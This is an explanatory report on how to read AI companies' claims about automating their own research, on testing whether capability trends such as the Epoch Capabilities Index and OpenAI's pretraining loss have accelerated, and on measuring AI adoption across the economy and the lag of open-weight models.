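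OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help, up from 13% in March. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. For the same reason, readers can learn little from the title alone about how much supervision the system needs.

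Anthropic's 26% figure avoids some of these problems because it covers research work as a whole, including tasks that nobody delegates. A task counts as "led" only once it reaches roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, so the figure could jump suddenly if many tasks improve slightly at the same time. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, so it is important that people check a sample of them.

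The total also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a task used to take up 30% of researchers' time, and now Claude leads it while people spend a sixth as long supervising. The task contributes 30 percentage points to the total under the old weights, but would contribute less than 7 if Anthropic weighted tasks by how people spend their time now (5 hours out of 75, down from 100). Weighting by current time would make extensive automation look small, because people spend little time on the tasks that AI takes over.

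### Why researchers' own estimates need checking

Anthropic's fourfold gain is an estimate by the tool's users, and METR has shown that such estimates can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial, in which sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. AI was randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

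The size of the programmers' error is more useful than the slowdown, which probably doesn't apply to the far more capable agents of 2026 or to people who know their code less well. The programmers thought a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error at Anthropic, but the company also thinks the true gain is somewhat below four, and it refers to METR's research.

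*We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (February 2026) describes problems with a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. Choosing tasks also distorts OpenAI's success rate, a problem that random assignment had removed in METR's original trial.

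Companies could avoid some of this by randomly choosing which teams get a new model first. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already use, and the company could compare the teams' results before the rest get the model.

The wording of a survey also matters. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, willingness to lose 40% of its people implies that agents make the rest about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6), far below fourfold. The companies, models and questions differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but reading only one would give a very different impression of how much agents help than reading only the other.

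Self-reports can also underestimate how much AI helps. Chan and colleagues point out that people get used to AI and raise their standard for what counts as a meaningful boost, or forget about tasks that are no longer part of their job. Some questions can hardly be answered without self-reports. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, a change that counts of tokens or tasks would not have revealed.

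### What an outside reviewer can add

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interview staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public learned less than METR did. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors.

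METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

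### A checklist for a new disclosure

1. Find the company's own page and write down what it counted and what it divided by. A share of merged code, a share of delegated tasks and a share of working time don't belong on the same chart.
2. Check whether the method changed. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so its 46% should be set against the 23% in the same report and not against the success rates published in September.
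3. Ask who chose the tasks. The company should give the mix of tasks at both dates, or results on a fixed set that it repeats each time.
4. Find out who judged success. If an AI did, look for a sample that people graded independently, and check what happened to the unclear cases.
5. Look for other things that grew over the same period. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but its computing had also grown significantly since 2025.
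6. Look for a measure of quality beside any measure of volume, preferably the number of defects that people found after the work was in use.
7. Treat staff estimates as opinions unless a trial or work records support them.
8. Consider which way the company would like the number to go. A high figure may attract customers and investors, while fear of government intervention may tempt a company to understate its automation.
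9. Check whether anyone outside the company saw the underlying data, who paid them, and what the company stopped them from publishing.

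## Checking whether AI progress has changed pace

An AI company can run twice as many agents without producing better models any sooner. To tell whether progress has sped up, an analyst has to understand how extra research activity leads to better AI, and then measure the models themselves.

### What faster coding does for the whole project

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

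overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in AI research and becomes eight times faster. In a 100-day project, coding would drop from 40 days to 5, and the other work would still take 60. The project would take 65 days, making it about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times faster (100/60).

The law assumes that researchers keep needing each kind of work in fixed proportions. A team that finishes 1.5 times as many projects would then write 1.5 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much as before. Either most of the extra code adds little, or researchers are substituting code for something scarcer, for instance by trying ten variants of an idea instead of working out which is best. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic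 assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model of this kind, research output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3.

Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. One reader replied that their team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. The volume of code can't settle this, because it is consistent with both 1.5 and 2.3.

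### Chips, ideas and the feedback loop

Experiments also need chips. If agents design ten experiments for every one that a company's computers can run, nine have to wait. The world's supply of AI computing is growing quickly but steadily. According to Mantell and Stewart, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, that quarterly addition grew about sixfold.

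Ideas may become a limit too. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, summarises the effect in one number:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. In the simplest version of the model,

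time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2.

Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, each round yields more research than the next round needs, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. A first doubling of 6 months is then followed by one of about 4 months and one of 3. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months.

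Companies' estimates of *r* may be too high, because some methods work better in larger training runs and training runs have been growing. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But with only the 10^25 operations used in 2025, the new methods might do no better than the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson expects the correction to be small, but it could matter near the dividing line. In this example it lowers *r* by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Companies could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale.

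Which kind of research gets automated also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, a company that automates only the design of models will speed up the smaller source of progress.

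### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Georgetown's CSET held a workshop on these questions in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different views of how automation would proceed. The evidence in the table below combines indicators from the workshop with inferences from each view.

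| Picture | Assumption | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress soon removes each obstacle, and gains compound | AI moves from coding to experiments to ideas in ever shorter steps, and efficiency growth speeds up |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but each gain contributes too little to the next | Automation keeps rising while efficiency growth slows |
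| Amdahl's law | Some activities resist automation and hold back the rest | The same tasks stay with people year after year, and the speedup levels off |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers keep taking on tasks that did not exist before, even if progress is fast |

CSET warns that new data may not settle the argument between people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that performance would soon catch up. When AI automates another batch of tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

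Anyone who writes down the camps' predictions in advance should therefore include dates. Without a deadline such as "within a year of getting better tools", no result could show that the prediction "models will catch up" was wrong.

The participants also disagreed about whether AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. It might need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each field. Large effects outside the companies would then come later than automation inside them, which would give governments some time. CSET suggests tracking whether AI needs fewer examples to learn a new task as AI research becomes more automated.

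### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

An analyst can also set aside the causes and measure whether models are improving faster. Because no single benchmark covers enough years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many of them through the models that took several. Epoch AI gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

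where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Suppose a 2023 model took only an easy test and a 2026 model only a hard one. Models from 2025 that took both show how much harder the second test is, which puts all of the models on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on this scale and GPT-5 about 150.

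Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That was above the earlier trend for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, but Mantell and Stewart caution that it is just one data point. Epoch now also calculates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance against Claude Opus 5.5, so a small lead in score may not show that a model is more capable.

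As with other capability scores, equal increases in the ECI are not necessarily equal improvements in capability, so a change in the trend's slope could come partly from the scale.

### How Epoch tested for a break

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch instead tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data that had not been used to fit them. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out individual results would change which curve predicted best, and whether more frequent releases could be mistaken for faster progress.

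Three of the four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Overall, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

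On the fourth measure, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently focused on in training. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace. The disagreement between measures still fits the idea that progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers train for.

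### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

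Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The choice of models also matters within Anthropic's data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data well.

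METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

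nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in November 2026, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. This is a serious objection, because OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily and its ECI trend has no second break. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay constant. If agents are the cause, it should keep rising as they improve, and other companies should speed up too.

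Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses METR's result to reassess the feedback loop. More capable AI has added a lot of research labour, and the pace of progress roughly doubled even though computing did not grow faster. This is evidence against some economists' view that a fixed supply of computing would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. Davidson regards the result as moderate evidence for an explosion and thinks it "could go either way". This reading assumes that AI caused most of the speedup, which nostalgebraist doubts. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster.

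### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e^loss, which is 2 in that case, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options.

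*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this measure for OpenAI's models and argued that all developers should use it to compare progress. OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

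The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. At 0.022 a year, the 0.08 fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models within about a year of each other. Most of the improvement before 2026 therefore came in one early step. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

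That long pause suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits both this account and the date of the break. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation but thinks any alternative has to improve on it. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

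The data have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) found that, among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a constant loss rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models. If the same holds for the leading companies, loss misses about half of their progress.

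METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability measure, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. METR presented the hypothesis on 5 December in a note that received less review than its usual research.

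A second company's record can help distinguish a general change from OpenAI's recovery. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Analysts should compare when any bends occur in the two curves, since differences in data and in how models divide text make the levels hard to compare.

### Judging the next apparent acceleration

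Before the new result arrives, an analyst should define the old trend by writing down the measure, the starting date, which models count and how far they normally fall from the trend line. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much an analyst could change the result by making those choices afterwards.

The next step, testing for a break in the trend, takes time. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, models usually land within 3 points of the trend line, and the analyst waits for a gap of 6 points. If the pace doubles, the gap grows by 15 points a year and reaches 6 in about five months. If the pace rises only 1.4-fold, it takes a year. The analyst also has to wait for later models, because one unusually large model can cause a jump. The gap will keep widening if progress has sped up, but later scores will run parallel to the old line if it hasn't.

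The same break should then appear in measures that don't share the same faults. The ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Tasks that developers don't train for and discoveries outside AI companies would be better checks. METR's *Notes* include an August 2026 study of public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. If only the trend in loss changes, as in OpenAI's data, the analyst should report that progress in pretraining has sped up and leave open whether AI progress as a whole has.

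Finally, the analyst has to rule out increased compute or spending as the cause. Performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If a company's training compute used to triple every year and now grows ninefold, which is two triplings, that alone could double the pace. Industry-wide figures are not enough, since a company can move chips it already owns into one very large run. The analyst needs the compute used for each major model, including reinforcement learning, along with spending on staff and data. Any change in pace that remains after these corrections could still come from a new method that people invented, so attributing it to AI takes separate evidence about who did the research.

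## Measuring how fast AI spreads through the economy and to other developers

Better models affect the economy when people and firms use them, and affect security when other developers match them, particularly developers who let anyone download their models. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can observe research inside AI companies, but adoption figures depend on which organisations are counted and what counts as use. Figures available in autumn 2026 showed that 25% of American businesses used AI, that 56% of the businesses in a large payments database paid for it, and that nearly nine in ten respondents to an international survey said their organisations used it regularly.

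### Who answers and what counts as use

The 25% comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which every two weeks asks 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, gives 17.3% for the first half of November 2025 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

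The 56% comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) points out that this misses free tools and AI features inside other software. On the other hand, Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. The highest figure is from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

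Much of the disagreement arises because some surveys count every firm once, while others weight firms by their number of employees. Weighting gives a higher figure because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes for the Federal Reserve that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports both measures for the same winter, with 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

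Surveys of executives give higher figures still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Allen cites a survey in which firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted AI in November 2025, while 41% of workers told a household survey that they used generative AI at work. Both figures can be right, because a firm with 1,000 employees counts as an adopter even if only 50 of them use AI. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use it.

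| Measure and date | Result | Whose use | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey, 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | American firms, each counted once | Use in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Census supplement, winter 2025–26 | 32% | American firms, weighted by employment | Use in a business function |
| Household survey, second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | American workers | Generative AI for work in the last week |
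| Ramp index, September 2026 | 55.9% | Businesses in Ramp's payments data | Any payment for AI that month |
| Executive survey, November 2025 | 78% | American firms, weighted by employment | The firm has adopted AI |
| McKinsey survey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents' organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function |

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and the household survey for the share of workers who do. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI. For early warning, the speed of publication also matters. The Census Bureau collected answers to the business survey between 5 and 18 October and published them on 22 October. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) describes a different Census survey, in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had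 used AI. The bureau collected those answers in June 2025 but did not release them until April 2026.

### When the question changes

A chart of Census data widely shared in September 2025 showed AI adoption among large American firms falling from about 14% to 12% in a couple of months. The drop was probably noise or a brief pause, and a government that had treated it as the start of a stall would have raised a false alarm. The Census Bureau changed the question that November, so the original series can't be extended, but on the new question adoption among the largest firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

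The old question was whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and the new one is whether it uses AI in "any of its business functions". This change alone raised measured adoption from about 10% to about 18%. Allen found that the relative increase varied by industry, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction can make the old and new series comparable.

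The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Measured use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, which suggests the new wording has had little effect so far. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer that they do not know, compared with 10% to 11% in Allen's figures for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. A statistics office can measure the effect of a wording change by giving the old and new wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample for a few rounds.

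Firms' plans may give six months' notice of AI adoption, though firms can hardly plan to use products that don't exist yet. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 they were nearly right, with over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% doing so. Since then they may have become slightly too cautious. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), no more than 23% of firms surveyed up to early May expected to be using AI within six months, and 25% were.

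### Breadth and depth

A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who directs agents all day both count as users. To separate breadth from depth, an analyst can split the total:

share of work hours assisted by AI = share of workers who use AI × share of users' hours that it assists.

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If AI users work average hours, AI assisted 14.5% of their work time at the start (4.1/28.2) and 16.1% at the end (6.3/39.2). The share of workers using AI therefore grew by 39%, while the share of users' work time that AI assisted grew by only about a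 tenth.

Other evidence also suggests most use is shallow. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do so in fewer than 3% of tasks.

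The amount of work each user hands to AI deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the number of users could keep rising even if AI stopped improving. If existing users suddenly handed over twice as many hours of work, better AI would be one of the likelier explanations.

### What companies' usage records add

AI companies can see what people use their products for, which few survey respondents could describe accurately. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude classify anonymised records of its own use in November 2025. They found more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations in the consumer product and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Fixing software errors was the most common task in both.

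Appel and colleagues also separated *automation*, in which people hand a task to Claude, from *augmentation*, in which they work with Claude or learn from it. Automation's share of consumer conversations rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have greatly overestimated how fast AI would take over tasks. Appel and colleagues think new product features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely, so the fall need not reflect a change in what people trusted AI to do.

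To compare places, they use an index:

usage index = a country's share of Claude use / its share of the world's working-age population.

Denmark's index is 2.1, so its residents use Claude about twice as much as expected from its population. Use became more even across American states between August and November 2025, and at that rate use per person would be equal across states within two to five years. Earlier technologies of similar importance took about half a century. But the estimate relies on three months of data, and Appel and colleagues say they cannot rule out much slower diffusion. They found no sign that low-use countries were catching up.

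Records like these cover only one company's customers, so they can be misleading about overall adoption. In Ramp's data, payments to OpenAI levelled off after most of 2025, while Anthropic grew sharply in early 2026 and became the provider that most businesses paid. An analyst with only OpenAI's records might have concluded that AI adoption had stalled, and one with only Anthropic's would have overestimated how fast adoption was growing. Governments could ask several companies for counts in the same categories and add them up.

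### The logistic curve and its unknown ceiling

Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual users have adopted, and slow again when few are left. The logistic curve has this shape:

adoption in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the speed. On this curve, ln[adoption / (*K* − adoption)] rises by *r* every year, which makes it easy to work with.

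Suppose adoption rises from 10% to 20% in a year. If everyone will eventually adopt, *K* is 100% and the ratio in the brackets goes from 10/90 to 20/80, so *r* is ln(0.25) − ln(0.111) = 0.81. Adoption reaches 50% when the ratio is 1, which takes another ln(4)/0.81 = 1.7 years. If the ceiling is 40%, the ratio goes from 10/30 to 20/20, which means half of the eventual adopters have already adopted and growth will slow from now on.

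Both curves pass through both points, so we can't tell from the data which is right. A year later, the curve with the higher ceiling reaches 36% and the other 30%, a gap smaller than the jump the Census Bureau produced by rewording its question. The difference is obvious after two years, when the curves are at 56% and 36%, but that is a long delay for a government that needed the answer early.

More data can rule out some ceilings. Census figures show that adoption rose by 0.9 percentage points in the twelve weeks to 19 April 2026, by 1.7 points in the next twelve weeks and by 3.1 points in the twelve weeks after that. With a 40% ceiling, growth should have slowed once adoption passed 20% in the spring. It sped up instead, which is evidence against a ceiling that low, although single surveys are noisy. The figures are consistent with a 60% ceiling, because adoption has not yet reached 30%.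 If the ceiling is 100%, the growth between November 2025 and October 2026 implies that half of American firms will use AI around the end of 2028.

The ceiling on adoption can also change, because a better model may be useful to firms that had no reason to use the last one. The ceiling also differs with how use is defined. Nearly every firm may eventually use AI once a fortnight, even if far fewer ever use it daily.

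### From more use to more output

Using more AI may not increase output. If a software company's programmers write twice as much code but the same few people test and approve it, customers may get little more software. To measure the effect on the economy, a statistics office has to count what reaches customers.

American workers, including those who don't use AI, reported in the second quarter of 2026 that AI saved them an average of 2.2% of their working hours, or nearly an hour in a 40-hour week. That was up from 1.6% in 2024. If they spent all of the saved time working at their usual rate, output would rise by about 2%. But METR's trials give good reason to distrust such estimates, and workers may not use the saved time to produce more. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

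### Jobs lost and jobs never created

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said it had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier. But these percentages are shares of firms, not workers, so a company that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as a shop that hires one person. A firm that stops filling vacancies may also answer "no change".

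According to Tabarrok, at least 92% of firms in every sector except information reported no change. The information sector, which includes software and publishing, also has the highest adoption in Ramp's data, so a wider effect on jobs might appear there first.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected more change than they had seen so far. They predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. A firm of 1,000 people could cut 0.7%, or seven jobs, by not replacing people who leave, in which case the change would not appear in a count of layoffs.

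If hiring for office jobs falls, AI will not necessarily be the cause, since higher interest rates can also reduce hiring. AI is unlikely to explain any decline that had begun by September 2023, when only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI could still deepen a decline that something else had started.

A stronger test would compare hiring for the same occupation at firms that adopted AI early and at similar firms that adopted it late. If a difference in hiring appeared only after adoption, and mostly in jobs whose tasks AI can do, the evidence that AI caused it would be much more convincing. A statistics office could run this test by linking firms' survey answers to payroll records.

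### Why productivity can lag adoption

Factories gained little from electricity when they first used it as a direct replacement for their central source of mechanical power. They gained more when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI and International Security* that people may be using AI in the same limited way that early factories used electricity. For example, an insurer that uses AI to draft the same letters for the same approval chain may save little until it changes that chain.

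Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, producing the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning its routines around AI. Output drops to 95 units with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm has built something valuable, but national statistics mostly do not count new routines as output. If the redesign later raises output to 110 units a year, the gain appears in the statistics only then.

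National averages also dilute the gain. If a quarter of the economy adopts AI and becomes 4% more productive, national productivity rises by only 1%. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Statisticians could therefore need several years to distinguish a real effect of this size from ordinary variation, so the lack of a visible gain is weak evidence that AI is not useful.

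### How analysts measure the open-weight lag

The spread of AI to other developers is easier to date. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − earliest date on which a closed model had at least the same score.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index of AI ability in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how old the matched capability was. Nobody can know how long open-weight models will take to reach 60 until one does, and the lag doesn't predict it.

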